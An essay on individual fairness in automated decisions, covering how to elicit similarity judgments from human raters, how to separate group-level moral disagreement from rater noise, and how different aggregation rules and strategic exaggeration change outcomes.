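A regulator would still need a source for the distances. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) proposed learning them from a "human fairness arbiter", someone who knows the field, answers honestly and has no explicit biases. The arbiter mostly answers questions that compare three people, such as whether applicant *a* is more like *b* or *c*, and only occasionally gives a numerical distance.

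The method starts by choosing one person, *r*, as a reference point. Triads are enough to sort everyone else by their distance from *r*, and the arbiter then gives numerical distances for a few people in that order. If *x* is 0.3 from *r* and *y* is 0.5 from *r*, then *x* and *y* must be at least 0.2 apart, so the program uses 0.2 as their distance. An underestimate is safe because it only makes the fairness condition stricter. For 1,000 people, this takes very roughly 10,000 triads and a few dozen numbers, while judging every pair would take 499,500 numbers.

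The estimated distance between two people who are both 0.3 from *r* would be 0, although they could be up to 0.6 apart. Ilvento therefore uses several reference people and takes the largest estimate.

The work is theoretical, and its main results assume either a single arbiter or arbiters who always agree. Ilvento didn't expect real arbiters to agree and regarded disagreement as useful information. If the arbiters' distances for a pair differed only slightly, the program could use the smaller one. If they differed a lot, Ilvento wanted the arbiters to discuss the specific cases, since they might have different expertise or society might lack a consensus.

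The bag case shows why taking the smaller distance works only when disagreements are small. Doing so would put the man 0.3 from the condemned case and 0.2 from the excused one. His chance of condemnation would have to be at least 0.7 and at most 0.2, which is impossible. The system could satisfy the condition only by making its verdicts on the two precedents less certain.

Ilvento left the choice of arbiters to philosophy and policy, but asked whether historically disadvantaged groups should select some of them. A developer who learns a separate similarity measure from each arbiter can add or remove arbiters later without starting again.

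A recent successor, *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026), also learns a measure from triads but allows for inconsistent answers. In a Bradley-Terry model, answers are partly random and approach a coin toss as the two options become equally close. This is more realistic for one hesitant person, but if a developer pooled answers from two groups that consistently disagreed, a single model of this kind would treat their disagreement as randomness.

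### Asking about pairs of defendants

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, used judgments about pairs of people instead of a numerical measure, because they thought that people often can't explain their idea of fairness but can recognise unfairness in a specific pair. Their framework allows four answers: the two people must get the same outcome, the first must do at least as well as the second, the second must do at least as well as the first, or there is no constraint. An ordinary distance can't express the one-sided answers, because it is the same in both directions.

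Forty-three undergraduates took part in a simpler version, which used records of defendants from Broward County, Florida. The records came from a study of COMPAS, a tool that helps American judges by predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants and said whether the two in each pair should be treated equally. The records gave age, sex, race and criminal history, but not whether the person had reoffended. Students received no guidance about fairness, so someone who thought the police target minorities could give less weight to a Black defendant's criminal history.

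For each student, a program looked for the most accurate predictor that kept its predictions for the student's "equal" pairs within a set gap of each other. Meeting this requirement reduced accuracy very little for some students and a great deal for others. The number of pairs a student had chosen partly explained the difference, and its correlation with the error rate was 0.69 when the gap was 0.3. But among students who had chosen about 16 pairs, error rates still varied by nearly eight percentage points.

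Those figures don't directly measure disagreement, because the students apparently saw different pairs. The 5,829 records make about 17 million possible pairs, so hardly any two students would have judged the same one. Some of the variation may therefore come from which pairs each student saw.

To combine people's answers, Jung and colleagues weight each constraint by the share of people who want it and limit the total violation. When they pooled all 1,432 constraints, the program could reach the best possible accuracy while violating them by about 25% on average. But because only the total is limited, the program can raise accuracy by breaking the constraints that lower it most. The people who want those constraints could therefore lose out. The researchers also stressed that the students they questioned weren't stakeholders, and suggested that a real application might question inmates.

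### Inferring similarity from ordinary decisions

Developers may already have records of people's past decisions. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, tested whether such judgments could supply a measure of similarity without asking anyone to compare pairs of cases. They used answers from 20 Americans who said they had served on a jury. Each participant rated how likely 200 defendants were to reoffend, on a five-point scale, and said whether each defendant should get bail.

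The researchers assumed that defendants with the same risk rating were similar, then used three algorithms to find measures of similarity that fitted the ratings. On defendants held back for testing, the learned measures were clearly better than ordinary distance at predicting which of two defendants had a rating closer to that of a third, but only slightly better at predicting the ratings themselves.

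The jurors differed enormously over bail, even for defendants they placed at the same level of risk.

| Juror's rating of the risk | Average share given bail | Most lenient juror | Strictest juror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely to reoffend | 99.6% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Unlikely | 96.6% | 100% | 77.9% |
| Neither | 84.7% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Likely | 43.1% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Extremely likely | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0% |

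Each juror chose which defendants to put at each level, so the rows don't compare decisions about exactly the same people. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that people can assess risk in the same terms and set very different thresholds. Wang and colleagues reported this variation but left the consistency of people's ratings for later work.

The ratings may also have little to do with fairness. Jurors earned a bonus for bail decisions that matched whether the defendant later reoffended, which encouraged them to predict accurately. A measure learned from their ratings therefore mainly describes which defendants seem equally risky, and does not show whether equally risky people deserve equal treatment.

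*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) returns to direct questions about fairness and tests whether a particular feature affects the answers. Participants recruited online judge the same 14 pairs of real defendants. One group sees only criminal history, while the others also see demographic information such as race. The defendants match on race, sex and age in four of the pairs and differ on all three in the other ten. If participants who see race judge those ten pairs differently from participants who don't, race has probably influenced them. Participants also say which features they think a model should use, so the researchers can compare those features with the ones that affect participants' judgments.

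### Which comments a moderator should treat alike

The largest set of direct judgments concerns online comments. For *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022), Dorner, Peychev and colleagues used software to change the group mentioned in real comments, for example from Christians to Muslims. They then asked American crowd workers whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one version but not the other. Workers could also say that deleting one comment would require deleting the other, but not the reverse.

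These one-sided answers are useful because swapping a word can turn a harmless remark into an insult. "It is so old" is an ordinary complaint about a film, but "It is so gay" uses a group's name as abuse. Workers also often distinguished a remark addressed to "you boys" from the same remark addressed to "you Hindus", which can sound mocking.

The table shows what workers thought the average American would say. Nine workers judged each pair in the first three rows, and five judged each pair in the last.

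| Groups swapped | Answers requiring equal treatment | Pairs where this answer won the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 83.5% | 96.6% |
| Black and white people | 82.2% | 94.5% |
| Christians and Muslims | 87.2% | 97.0% |
| Random pairs from a wider range of groups | 70.9% | 78.8% |

The majority vote overstates how much people agreed. Workers also gave their own opinions on the pairs in the first three rows, and the totals were within about a percentage point of their guesses about other Americans. But they answered the two questions one after the other, so some may have just repeated their first answer.

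Disagreement could well be greater in the general population than among the participants. After trouble with bots and careless workers, the researchers accepted only people who gave the intended answer to nine out of ten supposedly obvious pairs. This was sensible, but it may also have excluded some people with unusual views about fairness.

Single answers were unreliable for difficult pairs. The researchers picked 500 pairs that one worker had said should be treated alike but that their model was least certain about. Two more workers then judged each pair, and the majority answer differed from the first worker's for 47% of them.

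Dorner and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote but didn't think this was always right. A developer could instead require equal treatment whenever even one person asks for it. Another option is jury learning, which predicts individual raters' answers and decides by a panel whose makeup is set openly. Dorner and colleagues also recommended asking stakeholders and experts before using such judgments in high-stakes moderation.

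### Does the measure assume what it should establish?

Fleisher's most relevant objection here is that nobody can build the measure without first making moral judgments about fairness. In the admissions example, the two applicants are 0.01 apart only because someone has decided that family wealth shouldn't count. A person who thought good grades were more impressive from a poorer applicant would put them further apart, and the same admission chances might then satisfy the condition. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness can't define fairness, because it already relies on judgments about fairness. Westen makes a similar complaint about "treat like cases alike".

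One reply is that the measure was never meant to replace moral judgment. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) praises the framework for being modular, since it keeps legal and ethical concerns separate from training a system. A regulator can set the distances, and anyone who has them can check thousands of decisions for violations. The condition can therefore be used to test decisions against a moral judgment, but someone has to make that judgment first. This is a good defence of the method's usefulness, but anyone who makes it concedes Fleisher's point about the definition. Fleisher himself accepts that the method is useful as one tool among several.

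Jung and colleagues, like Ilvento, suggest a different reply, that people can recognise unfair treatment without having a theory of it. If so, their judgments about pairs of cases can be a starting point, much as observations are in science. But the people judging may be prejudiced. A poster on the same argument, *What’s fair about individual fairness*, notes that these biases are often systematic, so asking more people won't remove them.

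Ilvento proposed a partial check for bias. The developer asks an arbiter whether a sensitive feature should affect a judgment. If the arbiter says no, the developer shows the same pair of cases to others with that feature hidden or changed. This could catch biases that people disown, but not biases they openly endorse or ones involving a feature nobody thought to hide.

A developer also can't avoid moral judgment by relying on facts. Treating defendants as similar when they are equally likely to reoffend still requires someone to decide that this likelihood is what matters. The data can be skewed too. For example, the COMPAS records count a new arrest as reoffending, and arrests depend partly on whom the police watch.

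Fleisher also argues that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Suppose an admissions officer can't choose between a gifted musician and a gifted chemist. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher grade for the chemist should settle the choice, but often it doesn't. A single number for the distance between them may therefore be meaningless. Yes-or-no questions about equal treatment partly avoid this problem, because the officer can say the two needn't be treated the same without giving a number.

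### Which question to ask

Dorner and colleagues prove that when a system can give only two verdicts and never randomises, yes-or-no answers about equal treatment contain all the information needed to apply the fairness condition. The difference between two such verdicts is either 0 or 1, so the condition only separates pairs of cases that must get the same verdict from pairs that needn't.

Similarity ratings don't show where that line falls. With Group 1's measure, someone has to decide, for example, that a distance of 0.2 requires the same verdict and 0.8 doesn't. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) observes that most research has improved the distance measures but left this cutoff poorly specified. Asking raters whether two cases should be treated the same lets them draw the line themselves and tells them what the comparison is for.

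The drawback is that people's answers depend on the verdicts they would give as well as on how similar they find the cases. Imagine two judges who agree about how much riskier one defendant is than another. The first would refuse bail to both, so she says they should be treated the same. The second would release only the safer one, so he says they should be treated differently. A developer who saw only these answers might conclude that the judges disagree about similarity, when they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

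Raters can also say that two cases with little in common should be treated the same, just as they can find a theft and a cruel rumour equally wrong. Their answers about treatment may go out of date when the available outcomes change, for instance if courts become able to release people with electronic tags.

Asking people whether two cases should be treated the same separates the comparison from the verdict on either case, so a developer can revise a verdict without collecting the comparisons again. But this method is open to Shrader-Frechette's objection that raters may compare the cases in different respects.

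Equal-treatment questions suit a system that makes one kind of decision, such as whether to delete a comment. They are especially useful for checking whether a feature like religion affects the result. Similarity questions are better for a store of precedents, because the system has to rank many earlier cases and may use them for several kinds of decision.

A developer with the budget could take a small set of pairs and ask people both whether the two cases in each pair are similar and whether they should be treated the same. If two groups largely agree about similarity but not about treatment, they probably disagree about verdicts, and changing the similarity measure won't fix that.

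## Telling differences between groups from noise among raters

Two groups of raters will almost never give identical average answers, even if they have the same moral outlook. People misread questions, get tired or change their minds, and a developer recruits only some of the people in each group. If the developer can't tell this noise from a moral difference, it may build separate similarity measures for groups that don't need them, or hide a real disagreement by averaging the groups' answers together.

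### Why raters disagree

Researchers used to treat most disagreement among raters as error. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, describes a shift towards treating it as information. A developer choosing a rater pool needs to distinguish four causes of disagreement: carelessness, ambiguous cases, differences in outlook between individuals, and differences in outlook between groups.

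Carelessness includes honest slips as well as random clicking. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Errors like these are a reason to check the raters or recruit more of them, but a developer can't use them to decide which population to ask.

Raters can disagree because the description of a case is ambiguous. If the bag case doesn't say how similar the two bags looked, some raters will picture identical bags and others will picture a man who hardly glanced at his bag. These raters are judging different cases, so the developer should rewrite the description.

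Differences in individual outlook are real moral disagreements. For example, two sisters who grew up together may disagree about how much an innocent intention excuses. These disagreements matter when a developer decides how to combine judgments. But if every population contains the same mix of opinions, switching from one population to another won't change the average.

The choice of population changes the average judgment when an outlook is more common in one group than in another. Such a group can be defined by experience as well as by nationality or gender. If victims of theft give more weight to harm than other people do, a pool without them will produce a different similarity measure.

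### Four checks

A developer can separate these causes fairly well by collecting some extra data.

1. Ask each rater some of the questions twice, ideally on different days, and measure how closely the two sets of answers match.
2. Compare raters' similarity matrices, both for people in the same group and for people in different groups. If the groups differ in outlook, people should agree more with members of their own group.
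3. Shuffle the group labels at random many times and repeat the comparison each time. This shows how large a gap chance alone would produce.
4. Find out where the groups' average matrices differ. A gap only between cases that differ in intent suggests a disagreement about intent. A gap throughout the matrix may just mean that the groups use the rating scale differently.

Repeated questions won't catch a rater who gives the same thoughtless answer every time, so researchers add other checks. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a study of harmful requests to chatbots, included three items that told raters to answer within a certain range, and excluded the 8 of 108 raters who failed any of them. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) asked raters whether a scenario really tested the psychological statement paired with it.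 When the researchers deliberately mismatched 100 of the pairs, the share that raters rejected rose from 8% to 87%, so most raters were evidently reading the material.

A simple model shows what the correlations between raters mean. It rescales each person's ratings to have a variance of 1 and treats each rating as the sum of four independent parts. All raters share one part (with variance *C*), only members of the rater's group share another (*G*), a third is specific to the rater (*I*), and the last is error that changes with every rating (*E*). The four variances add up to 1.

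| Whose ratings | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same rater on two occasions | *C* + *G* + *I* |
| Two raters from the same group | *C* + *G* |
| Two raters from different groups | *C* |

Subtracting one correlation from another gives the size of each part. The model doesn't separate ambiguity from the other parts. Ambiguity adds to *E* if people read a case differently each time, and to *I* if each person sticks to one reading, so a developer also has to ask raters what they assumed about each case.

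### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer recruits 40 people from each of two groups and shows them four cases. Three come from the bag example, namely the deliberate theft of medicine (A), the mistaken taking of an empty bag (B), and the mistaken taking of a bag of medicine (N). In the fourth case (D), someone deliberately steals a bag that turns out to be empty. Each person rates the similarity of all six pairs of cases on a scale from 1 to 7, then rates them again a week later.

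Two sets of ratings from the same person have an average correlation of .60. The correlation is .40 between people in the same group and .15 between people in different groups. Under the model, 40% of the variation is therefore error, 20% is individual outlook, 25% is group outlook, and 15% is a view that everyone shares.

To test whether chance could explain the gap of .25 between .40 and .15, the developer randomly splits the 80 people into two sets of 40 and recalculates the gap, repeating this 1,000 times. Each split must keep a person's ratings together, because ratings from the same person are not independent. The gap never exceeds .03 in these splits, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

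| Pair | Differs in | Group 1 average | Group 2 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and N | Intent | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| B and D | Intent | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| A and D | Harm | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| B and N | Harm | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| A and B | Both | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| D and N | Both | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The groups agree that cases differing in both intent and harm have little in common. They disagree about cases that differ in only one, because Group 1 cares more about intent and Group 2 cares more about harm.

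Careless raters in Group 2 couldn't have produced this pattern. Random answers average 4, the middle of the scale, so they would move the group's averages towards 4 but wouldn't make A and N look more alike than A and D. If Group 2 had shared Group 1's outlook but a quarter of its members had clicked at random, its average would have been 4.8 instead of 5.1 for A and D, and 2.8 instead of 2.4 for A and N.

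The groups differ more than the correlations between individuals suggest. Averaging the ratings within each group removes most of the error and the differences in individual outlook. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the averages of two samples of 40 from the same group would correlate at .96, but the averages of these two groups correlate at only .36.

The checks don't explain why the groups differ. If Group 2 read a translation or was recruited through a different company, that could have caused the gap, and shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal it.

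### Ratings of harm

In the main studies of rater disagreement in AI, people rated single items, such as a comment or a chatbot conversation, rather than pairs of cases. This limits what the studies can show about similarity, because how harshly a rater judges items overall doesn't reveal which items the rater treats as alike. The most relevant results therefore show whether a feature matters more to some raters than to others.

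Li and colleagues asked 100 Americans to imagine an AI assistant giving a helpful answer to each of 150 requests, and to rate the potential harm from 0 to 100. A language model had written the requests, and the researchers mostly chose borderline ones. Other models scored each request for features such as crime, self-harm and the right to privacy.

These features explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Heavier social media users and people who had experienced more online abuse gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Part of the difference in explained variation comes from the design, because the requests ranged from harmless to plainly harmful, and raters' traits can't explain the variation this range produced.

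Some rater traits also changed how much particular features mattered. White raters weighted harm to children, crime and self-harm slightly more than other raters did, even though race on its own didn't predict how severe people's ratings were. A developer who compared only the average ratings of each race would have missed this.

However, these effects were tiny. Adding traits and their combinations with features raised the share of variation explained only from 27% to about 30%. The largest coefficient was 0.036, so if the ratings had a standard deviation of about 30 points, a typical difference in the trait would change the effect of a typical difference in the feature by only about one point out of 100. The researchers had more than 800 combinations of traits and features to search, so some of the weaker results are probably due to chance. Their analysis also seems to have treated each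 rater's 150 answers as independent evidence, which makes findings about 100 people look more certain than they are.

Individual outlook seems to matter more. When GPT-4.1 was given 100 of a rater's own answers, its predictions for other requests were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it was given the average answers of all raters. But some of this improvement may come from learning whether the rater tends to give high or low numbers.

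*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) gives some idea of how much such habits matter. In the study, 23 trained raters labelled the moral values expressed in about 35,000 tweets. A model that ignored who had supplied each label scored 62.6 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy that allows for rare labels. The score rose to 66.8 when the model learned how readily each person used each label, and to 72.8 when it could also learn how each person responded to the content. Habits therefore seem to explain about 40% of the improvement.

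### Region, country and moral values

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) provides the best test of whether people agree more with their own group. The researchers recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries and grouped the countries into eight regions. Each person rated how offensive 40 online comments were on a five-point scale, then answered a questionnaire about six moral values, such as care, loyalty and purity. The researchers also sorted people into six clusters by their moral values, regardless of where they lived.

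They then compared agreement within each group with agreement between the group and everyone else. In six of the eight regions, people agreed with their own group more than expected by chance, though only three of these results survived a correction for the number of tests. Only one of the moral clusters showed more internal agreement than expected by chance, but its ratio of internal to external agreement was the highest of all, at 1.46. In the cluster of people who agreed least with the questionnaire's statements, members agreed less with one another than with outsiders.

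Region generally marked out more distinct groups than moral values did. Moral outlook may still be important, because some clusters may mostly reflect how readily people agree with any statement. The regional differences were also small. North American raters agreed with each other at .14 and with other people at .11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary comments, because the researchers chose many of the comments for the disagreement they had caused among earlier raters.

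Davani, Díaz and colleagues had already analysed the same ratings differently in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023). Average ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. But differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions.

Moral values explained some of the individual differences. For each point by which people's concern for care exceeded their country's average, they rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The estimated effect of the country's average concern for care was larger, at 0.27 points, but with only 21 countries it was too uncertain to distinguish from chance (*p* = .087). Xu and Jurgens cite research by Davani's team as evidence that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. This may be true of individuals, but the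 size and uncertainty of the country estimate weaken the evidence.

Some of the gap between countries may come from recruitment. Ratings from China were unusually low, and more than two-thirds of the Chinese raters were aged 30 to 50, a larger share than anywhere else. Davani and colleagues acknowledge that this particular pool of raters could explain the low ratings. All raters had to read English well, which probably made the samples more alike than the countries' populations are.

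Regional differences were somewhat smaller among the half of raters who received a definition of extremely offensive language. The differences didn't disappear, so unclear wording can explain only part of them.

### Chatbot safety and other subjects

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected an unusually large number of ratings per item. They recruited 123 Americans to judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, then excluded 19 for careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating. The remaining 104 included 13 to 25 people from each of five racial and ethnic groups.

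Which group of raters agreed most with one another depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by a measure that corrects for chance, and White raters by the share who chose the most popular answer. None of the 19 people excluded for carelessness were Latino, so the high agreement among Latino raters may partly reflect careful work rather than a shared outlook, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

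The scoring rule could also turn small mistakes into apparent disagreement. Aroyo and colleagues counted a rater as judging a conversation unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of 16 detailed questions. If someone who thinks a conversation is safe mistakenly answers yes to 1% of questions, the chance of at least one mistaken yes is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. The researchers say that separating sincere beliefs from noise needs more work.

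Whether demographic groups differ seems to depend heavily on the subject matter. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared five datasets, including the chatbot conversations. For each dataset, the table shows agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the demographic characteristic that best predicted ratings.

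| What people rated | Raters | Agreement | Strongest characteristic | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 123 | .24 | Race | 0.56 |
| Offensiveness | 262 | .29 | Age | 1.35 |
| Doctors' communication with patients | 589 | .29 | Age | 2.53 |
| Politeness | 506 | .44 | Race | 1.43 |
| Toxicity of online comments | 17,172 | .27 | Age | 2.06 |

Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that demographic groups differ. People disagreed about chatbot safety even more than about doctors' communication, yet demographics predicted much less of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues suggest that judgments of harm are too complex for demographics to predict well. Careless answers could also have weakened any demographic pattern, since Xu and colleagues list all 123 safety raters and so seem to have kept the 19 whom Aroyo's team excluded.

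The coefficients give only a rough ranking. Their size can depend on the rating scale and on how the researchers grouped people, and picking the largest coefficient in each dataset exaggerates its size.

### When groups give the same answers

Taubenfeld and colleagues found almost no demographic differences. They asked 550 people, mostly from the United States and Britain, what someone should do in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a colleague who is spreading lies. In each dilemma, one option expressed a trait like assertiveness or empathy and the other opposed it. Ten people judged each dilemma. The table shows how often different groups preferred the option that expressed the trait.

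| Trait | England | US | Women | Men | Age 18–34 | Age 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% |
| Emotion regulation | 50% | 46% | 47% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 41% | 43% | 47% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 43% | 41% | 42% | 42% | 43% | 41% |

This is good evidence that none of these groups favours much more assertive or impulsive advice than the others. A developer who wanted only to match these overall tendencies could recruit raters in either country.

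But the figures are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so opposite differences could cancel out. Suppose the English favoured speaking up at work but keeping quiet at home, and Americans favoured the reverse. Both groups could then have the same average while disagreeing about which situations are alike. The researchers also told the language model that wrote the dilemmas to make the trait the better choice in some, the worse choice in others, and neither in the rest, which pushed the averages towards the middle. Ten raters per dilemma are too few to tell reliably whether groups disagreed about a particular one.

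### What a group says about its members

Even when groups differ on average, a developer can't assume that a particular member holds the group's typical view. Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, added components for demographic groups to models that predict how individual raters label toxic comments. The predictions didn't improve significantly. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports a similar result for large language models. Training them on raters' gender, age, race and education didn't significantly improve their predictions, but training them on the raters' own past answers helped a lot.

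Xu and colleagues did better with a model that sends each rating to different components based partly on the rater's demographics. It outperformed the other models for every demographic group in the toxicity data. However, it also learned about each rater individually and differed from the other models in structure, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from demographics.

The offensiveness ratings from 21 countries illustrate why nationality is a poor guide to individuals. Differences between individuals account for 39.5% of the variation, and differences between countries and regions account for 3.6%, so two countries from different regions would typically differ by about 0.43 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve and a developer picks one person at random from each country, the person from the stricter country will be the stricter of the two only about 62% of the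 time.

Yet averages of 100 people from each country would differ by about three times the standard error, so the developer would usually detect the gap. Orlikowski and colleagues' result is therefore a reason against filling in missing judgments from people's demographic profiles, or treating one Brazilian woman as speaking for Brazilians, but it doesn't show that the choice of population is irrelevant.

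### Whom to recruit, and how many

No characteristic predicted ratings well in every study, so a developer should probably start with ones that relate to the cases. Experience of online abuse predicted judgments of harmful requests better than race or income did. For cases about theft, the developer might recruit people who have been victims of theft, people who have been accused of it, and people who have been neither. Age also seems worth balancing, since it was the strongest demographic predictor in three of the five datasets and is easy to ask about.

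It also makes sense to measure moral outlook directly. After people have rated the cases, the developer can ask how much they think intent or harm should matter, and check whether the pool leans one way. A general questionnaire about values is less suited to this, because people who value care equally may still disagree about the man with the bag.

Balancing raters by country and gender is convenient, but it doesn't guarantee a range of moral views. A pool could include equal numbers of men and women from ten countries and still consist mostly of young graduates who speak English. Even so, balancing the pool could help people see the process as legitimate.

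The number of raters needed depends on how small a difference matters. If the ratings for a pair of cases have standard deviation σ within each group, then to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two group averages, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

*n* = 16σ² / *d*²

raters in each group. With a standard deviation of 1.5 on a seven-point scale, that means about 36 people per group to detect a difference of one point, and 144 to detect half a point. These figures are for one pair of cases. A developer who tests all 45 pairs of ten cases will find some false differences by chance, and guarding against that raises the requirement for a one-point difference to about 75 people per group. That is close to the 80 or so that a stable map needed in the Texas study.

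Many studies have fewer raters than this. The racial groups in the chatbot safety data had at most 25 members, and each region supplied as few as three ratings per comment in the offensiveness data. Researchers can pool many items to detect an overall difference in such data, but not to identify which items cause it. Aroyo and colleagues left the ideal number of raters to future research.

Even the shuffling test doesn't work with very small groups. There are only ten ways to divide six people into two groups of three, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance at least one time in ten. With four people in each group there are 35 ways, which is just enough to meet the usual 5% standard.

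Developers should also recruit more people than they need, because exclusions for carelessness can unbalance a pool. In the chatbot safety study, these exclusions removed 6 of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latino raters. Before replacing anyone, developers should make sure their checks test attention rather than agreement with the researchers' view of an obvious case.

A developer with a limited budget could start with a pilot of perhaps 40 people from each candidate group, then collect more ratings only for pairs of cases where the groups may differ. Language models can help choose the cases. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether four raters would disagree about the values behind an argument. The best model scored 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. But its predictions didn't show whether raters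 would disagree because of their outlook or because the argument was unclear, so the developer should try rewriting a divisive case more clearly before paying for more ratings of it.

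## Combining many people's judgments into one measure

After recruiting a mixed pool of raters, a developer still has to combine their judgments into one similarity measure. It can average everyone's weights or similarity matrices, let people vote on each case, give named groups a fixed number of seats, or count two cases as alike only if every group does. The same judgments can lead to different verdicts under different rules, so the developer has to choose a rule as well as the raters.

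### Twelve seats and one bag

In the bag case, the weight on intent (0.8 for Group 1 and 0.3 for Group 2) is also the man's distance from the deliberate theft, and the weight on harm is his distance from the excused mistake. If a share *p* of the pool belongs to Group 2, the average weight on intent is

0.8(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p*

The system excuses the man as long as the average weight stays above 0.5, so the verdict changes when Group 2's share of the pool, *p*, reaches 0.6. At 55%, Group 2 is the majority, but the system still excuses the man, as Group 1 would. Group 1's weight is 0.3 above the threshold and Group 2's is only 0.2 below it, so each member of Group 1 has a larger effect on the average.

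With fixed seats, the developer sets *p* directly instead of leaving it to whoever signs up. Suppose Group 2 gets seven of twelve seats and Group 1 gets five. The table shows the results of five ways of combining the twelve people's judgments.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average the weights | Distance 0.508 from the theft, 0.492 from the mistake | Excuse |
| Vote on the verdict | 7 to 5 | Condemn |
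| Take the median weight on intent | Distance 0.3 from the theft, 0.7 from the mistake | Condemn |
| Follow one person picked at random | 7 in 12 chance of following Group 2 | Condemn, with a 58% chance |
| Count cases as alike only if both groups place them within 0.35 | No shared precedent | None, so people decide |

Averaging makes sense if the numbers reflect how strongly people hold their views and stronger views should have more influence. Voting gives everyone the same influence on each case. But a vote produces a verdict rather than a measure, so the developer needs a new vote, or a prediction of one, for every new case.

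Averaging similarity matrices gives the same result as averaging weights here, because each distance is a weighted sum of feature differences. In real ratings, though, people use the scale differently, and a rater whose answers run from 1 to 7 moves the averages about three times as much as one whose answers run from 3 to 5. The developer can rescale everyone's answers to the same spread, but then a person who really sees little difference between the cases has as much influence as one who sees a lot.

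### Exaggerated answers

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million *Moral Machine* players to estimate a set of moral weights for each player. The average of these weights would determine whom a self-driving car spares.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what this averaging does to a minority. They imagined two groups, each with uniform opinions, and treated each group's weights as an arrow. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. In their model, the minority wins a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows with the angle. The arrows for the two groups in the bag case are 53 degrees apart. At that angle, a minority of 25% wins about 24% of disputes, but at 150 degrees it wins only about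 9%.

An angle that wide is possible only if the groups want partly opposite things. Populations mostly seem to agree on whether a feature makes an act better or worse, which keeps the angle below 90 degrees. Honest averaging therefore probably disadvantages minorities only slightly in most moral cases.

Dishonest answers are a bigger problem. With seven of the twelve seats, Group 2 narrowly loses the bag case. If its members reported a weight of 0.28 on intent instead of 0.3, the average would fall to 0.497 and the system would condemn the man. Group 1 could respond by reporting 0.81, and each group could keep exaggerating in turn. If they reached the extremes of 0 and 1, the average would be 5/12, or 0.417, and Group 2 would win. Feffer and colleagues proved a similar result for their model. In that model, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true weights,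 whatever the minority reports. Whenever neither group can gain by changing its answer, the majority wins every dispute.

One way to remove the incentive to misreport judgments is to take their median instead of their mean. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give the example of a person who thinks a chatbot's response deserves 3 out of 10 while two others give it 6. By reporting 0, this person lowers the mean from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 they want. The median stays at 6 whatever they report, so they gain nothing by lying. But Feffer and colleagues point out that when people form two groups, each with uniform judgments, the median matches the larger group's judgment and the smaller group has no influence, even if everyone is honest.

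Picking one person at random and using that person's weights avoids both problems, since nobody gains by lying and each group's chance of prevailing is proportional to its size. Economists have called this method "unattractive" because it leaves so much to chance. The system is also supposed to treat like cases alike, but if it draws a new person for each case, two men who each take a bag in identical circumstances may get different verdicts.

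How much exaggeration matters depends on who the raters are. Crowd workers who will never hear of the system again have little reason to exaggerate, but a company that publishes its rule for combining judgments and invites the affected groups to take part should expect some of those groups to exaggerate.

### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

Many methods for collecting judgments, including triads, produce rankings instead of numbers. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options. The voters could equally be raters ranking three precedents by similarity to a new case.

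| Raters | Closest | Second | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
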